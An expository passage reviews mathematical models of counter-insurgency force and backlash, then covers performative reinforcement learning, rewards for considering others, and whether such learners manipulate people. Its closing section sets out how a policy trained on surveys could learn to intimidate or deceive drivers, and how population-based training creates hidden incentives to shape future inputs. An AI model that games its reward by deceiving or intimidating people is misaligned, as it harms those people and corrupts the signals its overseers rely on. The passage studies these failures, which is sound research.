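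In *Optimal Control of Counter-Terrorism Tactics* (2025; first published in a journal in 2019), Bayón, Fortuny Ayuso and colleagues solved the model again with a new algorithm. They also corrected a slip in a formula that had kept the original team from finding the exact size at which fire becomes useful.

### The equation and the cost

A single number, x, stands for the organisation's strength, including its members, money and weapons. At x = 1 the organisation has the size it would reach if nobody fought it. The government chooses an amount of water, u, and an amount of fire, v. The rate at which x changes per year is

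τ + (1 + ρv)k·x^α − μx − β ln(1 + u)·x^δ − g ln(1 + v)·x

| Term | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| τ | A trickle of recruits who join whatever the organisation's size | τ = 0.00001 |
| (1 + ρv)k·x^α | Recruitment by existing members, which fire increases | k = 0.05, α = 0.75, ρ = 1 |
| μx | Members who leave for reasons unrelated to the government | μ = 0.05 |
| β ln(1 + u)·x^δ | Removals through water | β = 0.01, δ = 0.1 |
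| g ln(1 + v)·x | Removals through fire | g = 0.1 |

The logarithms give both tactics diminishing returns. Fire removes a fixed share of the organisation, so it removes ten times as many people from an organisation ten times as large. Water removes nearly the same number regardless of the organisation's size, because the government has a limited number of intelligence units. In the stock equation, the last two rows are X, and the extra recruitment ρvk·x^α is C.

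The government minimises the sum, over all future time, of

(cx + u² + v²)e^(−rt)

Here c is the yearly damage from an organisation of size 1, and Caulkins and colleagues set it to 1. The squares mean that doubling the use of a tactic quadruples its cost. The discount rate r is 5% a year, equivalent to a γ of about 0.95 per year. The formula has no separate term for dead or injured bystanders, so harm to them counts only through the recruits it produces.

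### When fire shrinks the organisation

When v is small, ln(1 + v) is almost equal to v. A small amount of fire therefore removes g·x per unit and recruits ρk·x^α per unit, so it shrinks the organisation when

g·x > ρk·x^α

Dividing both sides by g·x^α gives x^(1−α) > ρk/g. With the values in the table, the fourth root of x has to be larger than 0.5, so x has to be larger than 0.0625, which is the switching point. At x = 0.04, fire recruits 0.0045 per unit and removes 0.0040, so the organisation grows. At x = 0.16, it recruits 0.0126 and removes 0.0160, so the organisation shrinks. This calculation doesn't include the cost of fire, so fire below the switching point would be a mistake even if it were free.

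Force works only against large organisations in this model because α is less than 1, so recruitment grows less than proportionally with size. When the organisation quadruples in size, from 0.04 to 0.16, removals through fire also quadruple, but recruitment rises by a factor of only 2.8. Fire increases every member's recruiting by the same percentage, which adds more recruits per member in a small organisation because its members each bring in more recruits to begin with.

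The advice changes completely for other values of α. If α were 1, fire would shrink an organisation of any size, because g is larger than ρk. Caulkins and colleagues did not allow α to exceed 1, but it might if a large movement attracted people because it seemed likely to win. With α = 1.25 and ρ = 3, fire would shrink the organisation only if its size were below about 0.2.

In the model, fire also recruits hardly anyone when the organisation is tiny. This is odd, because an air strike on a village with no terrorists in it can still kill people whose relatives then join. If fire produced ρk recruits per unit whatever the organisation's size, the switching point would rise from 0.0625 to 0.5, and a government should avoid fire until the organisation had reached half its natural maximum.

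### Where the best policy leads

Bayón and colleagues used Pontryagin's minimum principle, which attaches a price to each additional unit of opponents, equal to all the future cost it would cause. The government increases each tactic until one more unit of it costs as much as the opponents it takes away are worth. For fire, this means

2v = price × (g·x/(1 + v) − ρk·x^α)

Under the best policy, an organisation that starts out large settles at a size of about 0.62, with water at 0.068 and fire at 0.146. The price there is about 15.3 and the bracket is 0.0191, so both sides of the equation equal 0.292. Each year fire removes 0.0084 and recruits 0.0051, or about six new opponents for every ten it removes. Water removes only 0.0006. The best policy therefore keeps recruiting opponents indefinitely, but it leaves fewer of them than doing nothing would. Damage and effort together total 0.64 a year,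 compared with 1 for doing nothing.

An organisation that starts out small enough settles at less than a millionth of its natural maximum. The government never uses fire on the way there, but it has to keep using some water because the trickle of recruits, τ, continues.

The dividing line is a starting size of about 0.013, where eradicating the organisation costs the same as letting it grow towards 0.62. From any larger starting size, letting it grow costs less. This is because the organisation grows very slowly and the government discounts the future, even though eradication from 0.013 costs a total of only 1.1 and a government already at the high steady state faces future costs of about 12.9. If nobody fought it, an organisation of 0.013 would reach only 0.055 after 20 years and 0.17 after 50, when damage counts for 8% of its full value. Ignoring it costs about 1.35 at a discount rate of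 5%, but about 9.5 at 2%. The cost of eradication would rise far less at the lower rate, because it falls mostly in the early years. A government that cared more about the distant future would therefore try to eradicate larger organisations.

So two governments with the same equation and the same aims could be right to follow opposite policies because one started earlier. *Optimal controls in multi-stage models of terrorism* (Singer, 2009) extends the model so that the government also chooses when to start using both tactics, since waiting may make them more efficient.

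Bayón and colleagues also calculated how efficient the tactics would have to be to bring the high steady state down to 0.4. Either raising g from 0.1 to 0.141 or raising it to 0.125 and doubling β would be enough. The yearly cost is about 0.43 in both cases, so they suggest a government could choose between the two on ethical grounds. Both options still involve fire of at least 0.14.

They could not confirm that the path to the high steady state meets the standard conditions that guarantee an optimum. When they made damage grow with the square of x, they could confirm that their solution was at least a local optimum, and the steady state fell only slightly, from 0.618 to 0.605.

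### Models built on other assumptions

Even without backlash, an organisation's initial size and makeup can decide whether it collapses or grows. *Understanding Terrorist Organizations with a Dynamic Model* (Gutfraind, 2018) divides an organisation into leaders and foot soldiers. Foot soldiers become leaders as they gain experience, new ones join in proportion to the organisation's strength, and the government removes a fixed number of each every period. A "sink line" separates the organisations that will collapse from those that will keep growing.

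A simpler version with one kind of member shows why. Suppose membership grows by 10% a year and the government removes 20 people a year. An organisation of 190 gains 19 and loses 20, so it shrinks, and the smaller it gets, the fewer people it gains. An organisation of 210 gains 21 and loses 20, so it grows. Water has the same effect in the fire and water model because it also removes almost the same number of people whatever the organisation's size.

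Gutfraind left backlash out to keep the model simple, and because its strength depends heavily on the measures used and the political situation. It can be added to the example by assuming that every two removals produce one recruit. The 20 removals then reduce membership by only 10, and the dividing line falls from 200 to 100. If each removal produces more than one recruit, the organisation grows at any size. In the model without backlash, extra force always helps and is most decisive against small organisations, the ones Caulkins and colleagues would not use fire against.

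*A Dynamical Model of Terrorism* (Udwadia, Leitmann and Lambertini, 2006) also tracks the people whom terrorists might recruit. Force removes terrorists at a rate that grows with the square of their number. Persuasion and concessions turn susceptible people into pacifists, who no longer listen to the terrorists. With one set of illustrative values, a region ends up with 400 terrorists if nobody intervenes, 361 if the government uses only force, and 14 if it uses only persuasion.

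Most of that difference comes from the units. Udwadia and colleagues gave force and persuasion the same coefficient, 0.0001, but they also multiplied the persuasion coefficient by the number of susceptible people. With 3,000 susceptible people, persuasion wins over 3,000 of them in the time force takes to remove one terrorist. The model has no budget that would make the two efforts comparable.

Persuasion alone also fails if terrorists arrive from other regions faster than the existing ones die. With 1.2 arrivals for every death, the number of terrorists grows without limit under persuasion, levels off at about 3,600 under force, and levels off at about 2,000 under both. Gutfraind describes this model as including backlash, but force in its equations only removes terrorists, so the model can't show when force would backfire. In the model, the number of terrorists can stay low for a long time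 and then rise steeply even though the government has changed nothing, so low numbers may not mean that a policy is working.

In *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?* (2005), Edward Kaplan and colleagues fitted a similar model to real attacks. They inferred the number of terrorists from the rate of attempted bombings. They estimated that killing suspects increased recruitment while arrests reduced the bombings, which fits the distinction between fire and water.

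Arrests look less attractive if each person's decision to take part depends on what their contacts do. Siegel (2011), in *Non-Disruptive Tactics of Suppression Are Superior in Countering Terrorism*, simulated networks of such people. Tactics that left everyone in the network nearly always worked better than tactics that removed people, and their advantage grew as people became more inclined to take part. Caulkins and colleagues class arrests as "water", but an arrest removes someone from a network just as a killing does.

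The opponents in all these models follow a fixed formula, but real opponents can plan. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2004), Peter Rosendorff and Todd Sandler modeled a game in which the government first decides how aggressively to act and the terrorists then choose between ordinary and spectacular attacks. Aggressive action makes attacks harder to carry out, but it can also bring in recruits who make a spectacular attack feasible, so the danger could rise even as the number of attacks fell.

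Governments don't always choose freely either. *Approaches to Modeling Insurgency* (Kott and Skarin, 2016) describes a model of the Irish War of Independence in which British coercion increased resentment, resentment produced insurgents and attacks, and the attacks led to more coercion. The British public grew weary of the war, which created pressure to withdraw. By contrast, the government in the fire and water model can keep fighting at the same level forever, and at the high steady state it has to.

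### Where the numbers would come from

Caulkins and colleagues chose their parameter values instead of estimating them. They made fire about ten times as powerful as water against an organisation at full size, and about as powerful as water against one a tenth that size. They set ρ so that fire would account for 20 to 30% of recruitment, but it accounts for only 13% at the high steady state.

Field studies could supply some of the numbers. The delay before new recruits act is probably the easiest to estimate, since researchers in Afghanistan found the largest rise in attacks about 14 weeks after troops harmed civilians. But ρ and g are hard to separate. The comparison of Vietnamese hamlets showed only that C − X was positive. In this model, that could mean that bombing provoked unusually high recruitment or removed few insurgents, or that the local Viet Cong were below the switching point.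 We can't tell from the hamlet comparison which explanation is right, and they have different implications for bombing a stronger organisation.

To estimate α, researchers would have to compare the effects of similar force on organisations of different sizes, in places that were otherwise alike. Even then, ρ may differ from place to place. People seem to punish foreign troops more than local fighters for the same harm, so an estimate from one war could be badly wrong in another.

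A more basic difficulty is that even a perfect count of current opponents isn't enough to calculate x. The government would also need to know how large the organisation would become if nobody fought it, which nobody observes because governments do fight. Suppose a government counts 5,000 opponents. If their natural maximum is 125,000, then x is 0.04 and fire would make the organisation grow. If the maximum is about 31,000, then x is 0.16 and fire would shrink it.

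Kott and Skarin give the example of the debate among American leaders in 2006 and 2007 over whether to send more troops to Iraq. Most of the leaders probably agreed that the troops would protect some Iraqis, anger others and perhaps make the Iraqi government complacent, but they disagreed about how large each effect would be. Violence fell after the troops arrived, and people still disagree about whether the troops were the reason. Kott and Skarin add that few people would claim that models of this type can reliably predict the course of an insurgency. They think the models are mainly useful for exposing side effects and showing which assumptions matter.

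### Stronger, delayed or abrupt recruitment

Doubling the strength of recruitment, ρ, makes the switching point 16 times as large, because the switching point is the fourth power of ρk/g. The table shows the switching point and the high steady state for four values of ρ, with everything else unchanged.

| ρ | Switching point | Stock at the high steady state | Fire at the high steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
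| 0.5 | 0.004 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |

Fire is useful against almost any organisation when ρ = 0.5 but against none when ρ = 2. The field evidence, including the Vietnam study with its wide intervals, is far too imprecise to distinguish these values.

A mistake about ρ can also make fighting worse than doing nothing. Suppose a government believes ρ is 1 and keeps fire at 0.146 and water at 0.068, but ρ is really 2. The organisation settles at about 1.02, slightly above the size it would have reached if nobody had fought it. With water alone, the government could have held it at 0.94.

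A delay in recruitment makes much less difference if the government knows about it. If recruits appear 14 weeks after the fire that provoked them, discounting lowers the switching point only from 0.0625 to about 0.059. Even a five-year delay lowers it only to about 0.023. Both figures assume that an opponent does the same harm per year whenever they join. But a government that judged each operation after a month would miss almost all the recruits, estimate ρ as close to zero and conclude that fire works against organisations of every size.

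The best policy takes a different form if recruitment jumps once fire passes a threshold. In the fire and water model, each unit of fire adds the same amount of recruitment. Suppose instead that people in a country with an organisation of size 0.04 tolerate fire up to 0.1, after which recruitment jumps by 0.001 a year and rises no further. Fire below 0.1 then shrinks the organisation, fire between 0.1 and 0.28 makes it grow, and fire above 0.28 shrinks it again. The original model would rule out any fire against an organisation of this size. Data from fire below 0.1 would not reveal the jump, and a government that increased its force slightly and saw the organisation grow could not tell whether to use less force or much more.

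*The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) studies curves of this type. The model is based on equations that Frederick Lanchester published in 1916 to describe air combat. In one version, civilian harm has little effect on recruitment until it passes a threshold. Recruitment then rises sharply and levels off when the insurgents run out of people they can reach. In another version, recruitment rises to a peak as harm increases, then falls because insurgents run short of resources or the communities that suffer the damage turn away from them. Such curves can produce several stable outcomes, so the two sides' initial strengths may decide who wins. In some circumstances, a government that increases its firepower loses a war it would otherwise have won.

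The curve that rises and falls resembles the pattern of attacks that Eastin and Gade found in Iraq. But Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki base its shape on historical cases, including the brutal campaigns in Guatemala and El Salvador, not on measurements of recruitment. If a government put such a curve into the cost formula of Caulkins and colleagues, the policy that minimizes the formula could be extremely heavy force, because the formula leaves out civilian deaths.

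## Can an AI system learn such a policy from experience?

A government that doesn't know how strongly people react to force can't calculate its best policy in advance, so it would have to learn from the results of its actions. The most relevant methods come from performative reinforcement learning, Mandal and colleagues' framework in which the deployed policy affects both rewards and transition probabilities. Its algorithms can find stable policies and sometimes better ones. But they need far more deployments than a government could make, and most of the theory assumes that the effects of earlier policies on people eventually fade.

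### Retraining when actions have later consequences

The simplest example in Mandal and colleagues' paper has one state and two actions, which could stand for searching a lorry and waving it through. Suppose officers search a share θ of lorries. With one choice of numbers, a search earns 0.5 − 0.2θ on average and waving a lorry through earns 0.5 + 0.2θ, perhaps because searches deter smugglers. The average reward is then 0.5 + 0.2θ(1 − 2θ), which peaks at 0.525 when officers search a quarter of the lorries.

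But in the data collected under this policy, searches earn 0.45 and waving lorries through earns 0.55. Retraining therefore ends the searches, the deterrence disappears, and every lorry earns 0.5. Never searching is the only stable policy, and it is worse than the optimum.

For problems with many states, Mandal and colleagues use a form of repeated retraining called repeated policy optimisation. After each deployment, the learner measures the new rewards and transition probabilities and finds the policy that would do best if they stayed fixed. To score a policy, it takes the total discounted reward and subtracts ½λ times the sum of the squares of the number of times the policy takes each action in each state, discounted by γ. This penalty favours policies that spread their choices, and it makes the best policy change less when the environment changes.

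In the lorry example, with γ at 0.9, retraining changes the share of searches from θ to 0.5 − 0.02θ/λ, or to zero if that is negative. If λ is 0.01, the share alternates between 0 and 0.5 forever. If λ is 0.04, it settles at a third and the average reward is 0.522, close to the best possible. If λ is 1, it settles at 0.49, almost a coin toss, and the average reward falls to 0.502.

Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges if

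λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states, and ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the transitions to the policy. This is a very cautious condition. In the lorry example it requires λ to exceed 4,800, although anything above 0.02 is enough, and a penalty of that size would make officers toss a coin for every lorry. The formula also gives much more weight to transitions than to rewards. With ten states, a given sensitivity counts 25 times as much if it is in the transitions.

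In the experiments, a learner steers a figure towards a goal on a small grid. Each move carries a small penalty, and some squares carry a heavy one. Other agents can overrule a move by majority vote. They incur a small penalty for doing so, but sometimes have reason to because their maps differ slightly from the learner's. The learner starts with a policy that assumes nobody will interfere, then retrains for 1,000 rounds as the others respond. With λ at 1, the learner's policy stabilized when the others' responses varied smoothly with it, but not when they switched abruptly to whatever was best for them. Even with smooth responses, it stabilized only if λ was large enough.

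These other agents are penalized for most of the same things as the learner, and their objective includes the figure reaching the goal. The experiments therefore test cooperative adaptation, and no agent becomes an opponent.

### Gradual change and large problems

People rarely change their behaviour completely as soon as a policy changes. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) models this by letting the new environment depend on the previous one as well as on the policy. It adapts Brown and colleagues' idea of deploying the same policy several times before retraining, so that the environment has time to settle. It also proposes using data from all of these deployments, with more from the recent ones. For instance, if each deployment supplies twice as many examples as the one before, 700 examples from three deployments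 would be split 100, 200 and 400.

In a version of the grid where the second agent moved halfway to its new response each time, this method settled faster than both retraining after every deployment and using only the latest data. The theory assumes that if a policy stays in place long enough, the environment approaches the same state regardless of what happened before. Under this assumption, a village that was bombed and then treated well for long enough would end up like one that was never bombed.

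A realistic problem may also have too many states to treat each one separately. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, describe each combination of state and action by a short list of features, and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in those features. The amount of data needed then grows with the number of features instead of the number of states. The designer must know the right features in advance, and those features must distinguish policies that behave differently. More regularisation can compensate when rewards respond strongly to the policy, but the proof holds only if transitions respond weakly enough, however much regularisation is used.

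### Aiming for the optimum

All of these methods look for a stable policy. To find the optimal one, a learner has to compare policies in the environments they each produce. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) does this by deploying pairs of policies that differ slightly from the current one in opposite directions. Suppose officers are searching 10% of lorries. Searching 5% gives an average reward of 0.509 and searching 15% gives 0.521, so they should search more. Retraining would lead them to search less, because at 10% a search earns 0.48 and waving a lorry through earns 0.52.

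Chen and Huang proved that their method can get as close as the designer wants to the optimum of an objective that includes a bonus for randomness. The proof requires that the environment responds smoothly, that every state comes up reasonably often under every policy, and that the regularisation outweighs the environment's response. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many policy evaluations, each of which requires deploying another policy.

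*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) calculates the direction of improvement instead of finding it by trial. Standard policy-gradient methods estimate how the total reward would change if the policy changed and the environment did not. The paper adds one term for the change in rewards and another for the change in transitions. At a search rate of 10%, the standard term is −0.04 and the reward term is +0.16. The transition term is zero because the example has only one state, so the total is +0.12, which matches the slope from the trials at 5% and 15%. But the learner needs a formula for how the environment responds to calculate the new terms, and a government facing an unfamiliar population doesn't have one.

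In the grid world, this method reached an average return of about 18 after 1,000 rounds, while Mandal and colleagues' algorithm stayed near zero and Rank and colleagues' improved little. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result. Even in the most favourable case that Basu and colleagues analyse, the policy may fall short of the optimum by half the difference between the best and worst conceivable returns. They also say that the grid world is the only benchmark for such algorithms, so nobody knows how well any of them would do elsewhere.

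### Stability without assumptions about the response

The convergence proofs for these methods assume a limit on how sharply the environment responds. This assumption is hard to check and probably false if opponents can switch tactics suddenly. Farina and Perdomo showed that, in prediction problems, a designer can drop it by choosing at random among several policies. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, found that this only partly works when actions have later consequences.

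Mandal uses "global stability" for Farina and Perdomo's condition that no single alternative would have earned more, on average, in the environments that the mixture produced. Local stability is a weaker condition that adds up what the alternative's choices would have gained in each state, weighting each state by how often the deployed policies visited it rather than how often the alternative would have. If a single policy is locally stable, no slight change to it would improve the result in the environment it has produced.

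Mandal proved that a simple algorithm approaches local stability no matter how the environment responds, even if the response is abrupt. After each deployment, the learner raises the probability of the actions that did well in each state, and raises it more in states that came up often. The error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of deployments. With ten states, four actions, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 10, and the theorem guarantees an error below 1 after about 69,000 deployments.

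Mandal proved that global stability may be impossible, using an example called the survival chain, which the AI model Fable 5 generated. In a simple version, a convoy has to cross two valleys, each with a left road and a right road. Opponents know how the convoy chooses its roads, and they mine either both left roads or both right roads, whichever will stop the convoy more often.

Suppose the convoy alternates at random between two policies, both close to tossing a coin in each valley. One slightly favours left, so the opponents mine the left roads, and the other slightly favours right, so they mine the right roads. About a quarter of convoys get through. This mixture is almost exactly locally stable, because changing the choice in one valley wouldn't help. A convoy that always went left in the first valley and tossed a coin in the second would get through half the time when the right roads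 were mined and never when the left roads were, which is still a quarter overall. The mixture is not globally stable, because a convoy that always went left in both valleys would get through whenever the right roads were mined, which is half the time. Mandal proved that no other mixture is globally stable either.

This failure is less serious than it sounds. If the convoy really did start going left every time, the opponents would mine the left roads and no convoy would get through. A quarter is the best that any policy can achieve against these opponents, so the mixture that fails the test of global stability is also close to performatively optimal. (A convoy that tossed one coin for both valleys and kept the result secret would get through half the time, but the opponents in this model respond to whichever policy the convoy has drawn.)

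Mandal also considered environments in which transitions may change abruptly but only within a fixed range. Let b be the most that the probabilities of the next state can differ in total from some reference. A similar algorithm then achieves global stability to within

γb/(1 − γ)³

plus an error that shrinks as deployments accumulate. Suppose b is 0.01, so that the policy can shift at most half a percentage point of probability from one outcome to another. With γ at 0.9, the error floor is 9, when the total reward can be at most 10. The guarantee is almost empty even though the environment hardly responds.

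The minimum achievable error could be much lower. Mandal proved a lower bound on the error, which is only about 0.011 with the same numbers. This bound applies to a learner that has at least 20 actions and, if it has exactly 20, has seen at most about 8,300 runs through the environment. With unlimited data, perfect global stability is still impossible in the survival chain, but the unavoidable error there is only about 0.0002. It's unclear where between these bounds a typical problem would lie.

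### Why changing transitions are harder than changing rewards

Mandal's results hold however rewards respond to the policy, so the difficulty comes entirely from transitions. Suppose an alternative policy would gain one point at a crossroads in half of the rounds and lose one point there in the other half. If only rewards change between rounds, the alternative reaches the crossroads equally often in every round, so its gains and losses cancel. If transitions change too, it might reach the crossroads only in the rounds when it would gain, for an average gain of half a point. A learner can therefore make good choices on average at every crossroads and still do badly overall, because the crossroads a policy reaches can vary from round to round.

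Errors also build up because a small change in where one step leads affects every later step. This is one reason the floor rises so steeply as γ approaches 1.

Recruitment mainly changes transitions, so the same actions lead to different situations. If searches turn a street hostile, later patrols there will face ambushes and get fewer tips. By contrast, the same search simply earns a lower reward if people only complain more about each one.

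Learning a policy is harder still when opponents also learn. Mandal also analysed a version of the survival chain in which a second player chooses which roads to mine and gains whatever the first player loses. Each player can approach local stability by learning independently, but a locally stable mixture can be far from globally stable, even though the rules never change.

### The cost of learning by trial

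In these algorithms, a bad policy reduces reward for one round and provides useful data. With real people, it may also create opponents who remain after the round ends. Suppose an opponent does one unit of damage per period and γ is 0.95. The total discounted damage is 20 if the opponent never leaves, compared with 1 if they leave after one period. A designer who assumes that the effects of mistakes last one period, when they are actually permanent, would underestimate the harm done by learning by a factor of 20.

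Rank and colleagues also ran their experiments for an unrealistic number of deployments, almost 12,000. In Afghanistan, the rise in attacks after civilian deaths peaked about 14 weeks later. If each deployment had to last that long, 12,000 of them would take more than 3,000 years. Testing policies in many districts at once would provide more data per round, but the rounds of retraining would still have to happen one after another.

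Lasting effects also distort comparisons between policies. Suppose a harsh policy adds ten opponents evenly over a month, and is then replaced by a mild policy that adds none. The average number of extra opponents is five during the harsh month and ten during the mild one, so the mild policy looks worse. If the government had tried the mild policy first, the averages would have been zero for the mild policy and five for the harsh one, and it would have correctly concluded that the mild policy was better.

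Some methods also require situations that a government can't recreate. Chen and Huang's method requires every state to keep recurring under any policy, and Mandal's sample-based algorithms must collect data after every deployment by starting from chosen states and trying every action there. A simulator can do this by restarting, but nobody can return a bombed village to how it was before the bombing and try something else. Mandal lists as an open problem environments that adjust gradually, where such resampling may not be available.

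### Learning from history, simulations and small changes

Past events can provide some of the data without creating new opponents. In Vietnam, for example, planners bombed some hamlets more than similar ones because of how the hamlets' scores were rounded, so the outcomes can be compared. A learner could use this comparison to estimate a transition probability, in this case the chance that a hamlet becomes more hostile after a strike.

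It would not show how that probability depends on the policy as a whole, because the comparison leaves out any effect the air war had on all hamlets alike. To estimate the extra terms in Basu and colleagues' method, a designer would need to compare places or periods with different policies, such as the regions commanded by the Army and the Marines, and those comparisons are much less reliable.

Historical data also have to include the actions the new policy would take. Mandal and colleagues assume that the deployed policy takes every action the best policy would take, in the same states and not too much less often. If an army has always answered an ambush with artillery, its records can't show what would happen if it held its fire.

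In a simulation, a learner can make thousands of mistakes without hurting anyone. But the designer has to program how people respond, and the learner can discover only the consequences the designer included. The simulated agents in the grid world can't become angry, so training there can't teach a learner to avoid angering people. Simulation is more useful for rejecting policies than for proving them safe. If a policy does badly under several plausible assumptions about how strongly its actions recruit adversaries, there is little reason to try it on people.

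Small changes to an existing policy limit the damage from any single trial, but their effects are hard to detect. In the lorry example, the difference in reward between searching 5% and 15% of lorries is 0.012. If each lorry earns a reward of 0 or 1, officers would need to observe about 14,000 lorries under each policy for this difference to be twice its standard error. Halving the gap between the policies would raise that number to about 56,000.

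Testing a smaller change can therefore increase the total harm. Suppose a government tests a harsher policy, and the number of recruits per person affected is proportional to the increase in harshness. Halving the increase requires four times as many people for an equally precise result, so the test produces twice as many recruits. The government can avoid this by testing a milder policy instead. This risks losing some deterrence, but if force does recruit opponents, the test will create fewer of them than continuing the current policy would.

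### Rewarding a policy for other people's prospects

Another approach is to penalise the policy for harming people, whether or not they become opponents. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to an agent's reward for the situation it leaves behind. When the agent finishes its task, its reward for the final step is

α₁ × its own reward + γα₂ × the expected value of the final state to others

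The value of a state to someone is the total reward that person can expect from then on. The agent doesn't know exactly what others want, so it averages over a range of possibilities. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients, and an agent with α₂ = 0 ignores everyone else.

In one experiment, two agents each need the same key to enter a factory and make a box. They act at the same time, so here the first agent receives a share of the second's reward at every step, not just at the end. The second agent follows a fixed routine. The first agent's behaviour depends on how heavily it weights the second agent's reward.

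| Weight on the other agent | What the first agent does | Its own reward | The other's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so even a very small weight is enough to change its behaviour. Much of the harm that turns people against a policy may be avoidable with a similarly small sacrifice. For example, officers could search lorries with fresh cargo first and lose almost nothing.

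Large weights can also cause problems. In another example, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden, and the garden's owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through. An agent that ignores the owner takes the short path, and one that gives the owner a weight of 1 walks around. With a weight of 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence so that a third agent has to walk around too. A policy that gives one group a large weight may restrict another group, which could then resent the AI system.

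Averages can also hide the people most likely to become opponents. Suppose a policy makes 100 residents slightly better off, by 1 point each, and ruins one family, which loses 50 points. The total is still positive, so an agent rewarded for it would favor the policy. Alamdari and colleagues offer two alternatives: one scores only the worst case, and the other counts losses relative to the starting point but ignores gains. Either would make the agent take the ruined family into account.

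*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same method to a robot that cooks in a shared student kitchen. The robot should clean up, leave some milk for others and keep allergens away from their food. The paper also restates a version that rewards the agent for how many things other people can still do. If residents of a town have ten equally likely plans, such as going to market or visiting relatives, and a roadblock prevents three of them, the agent loses 0.3α₂ in reward. For this version, the designer has to list what people might want to do, but doesn't have to measure how much they care about each thing.

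This approach has two advantages over counting opponents. The penalty arrives when the agent finishes its task, so the learner doesn't have to wait for recruits to appear or work out which action created them. It also protects people who are too weak or frightened to fight back. Penalising a policy only for creating opponents would give it no incentive to spare them.

But the model leaves out retaliation, because the other agents follow fixed policies. The owner of the garden never tries to stop the people who trample it. The penalty therefore reflects how much harm people suffer, and a designer would still have to find out how much opposition that harm creates. An agent may also have a reason never to finish, because the penalty comes only at the end. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, waiting ten steps reduces the penalty by about two thirds. Alamdari and colleagues proved that the agent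 will finish if there is no discounting, every step gives a negative reward and finishing is always possible.

The hardest part is finding out what others value. Alamdari and colleagues suggest observation, simulation or asking many people, but test none of these. They acknowledge that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, which makes the weights hard to choose. Observation is especially unreliable where people are already afraid. If residents have stopped going to market because of the checkpoints, an agent that learns from their behaviour may conclude that they don't care about the market and that closing the road would do them no harm.

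## Could a system trained to avoid opposition manipulate people instead?

A policy ignores the opponents it will create later if its discount factor γ is low. Raising γ gives it a reason to prevent them, but also a reason to change people in whatever way most easily lowers future opposition, whether by repairing the damage or by lying about it.

Suppose 100 drivers regularly pass the imaginary customs post, and 40 of them have become hostile because searches spoiled their cargo. The table gives invented effects for five responses. The reward starts at zero and falls by one for each hostile driver and by the cost of the response.

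| Response | Hostile drivers | Drivers who admit it in a survey | Cost | Reward based on the survey | Reward based on true attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 | 40 | 0 | −40 | −40 |
| Redress: pay for the spoiled cargo | 15 | 15 | 20 | −35 | −35 |
| Persuasion: explain honestly why searches are needed | 30 | 30 | 2 | −32 | −32 |
| Concealment: blame the lorries' refrigeration | 20 | 20 | 1 | −21 | −21 |
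| Intimidation: search anyone who complains again | 60 | 5 | 5 | −10 | −65 |

A policy trained on the survey would intimidate drivers. If the post could read drivers' minds, a policy trained on that reading would lie to them instead. Better measurement therefore removes the incentive to intimidate but not the incentive to deceive. Redress is never the best choice here because the reward counts drivers' anger but not their losses.

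### Making the system short-sighted

A designer might try to prevent manipulation by setting γ to 0, since a policy that values only immediate reward gains nothing from changing how people behave later. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this works. They call any change in a learner's inputs that its own behaviour causes "auto-induced distributional shift". Such a change can be desirable, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer, but they worry about incentives to cause changes that the designer doesn't want. They call such an incentive "revealed" if the learner would act on it given enough training, and "hidden" if it would not however long it trained.

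In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous moves. Defecting adds half a point now but subtracts one point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −½. With γ at 0, the agent should still defect, because only the immediate half-point counts. An agent that cooperates fails the test, since it is giving up reward now to improve its future situation.

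Agents trained with a simple algorithm almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the agents often failed. Each learner still had a γ of 0, but learners that had cooperated in the last round scored higher in the current round, so the selection step tended to copy them.

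Even without a selection step, Q-learning, another common algorithm, failed in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. Q-learning estimates the value of each action from experience. An agent that usually repeats its last move will mostly defect after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperate after cooperating, which earns 0. It can then estimate that cooperating is as good as defecting.

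So a low γ doesn't guarantee that the whole training process is short-sighted. Suppose a police force tried twenty short-sighted patrol policies in different districts, kept the ones where complaints fell, and copied them elsewhere. That would be this kind of selection step, and some of the policies it kept might have reduced complaints by frightening people out of complaining.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommender had to predict which article each user would click. Showing users an article made them more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests drifted further and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of one type of user. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based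 training caused more drift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests the problem could grow as systems improve. But the researchers built these shifts into the simulation, so it can't show how easily real readers change.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that whatever one learner does to improve its future situation benefits the next learner to arrive. In the simple tests, this reduced failures almost to the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation.

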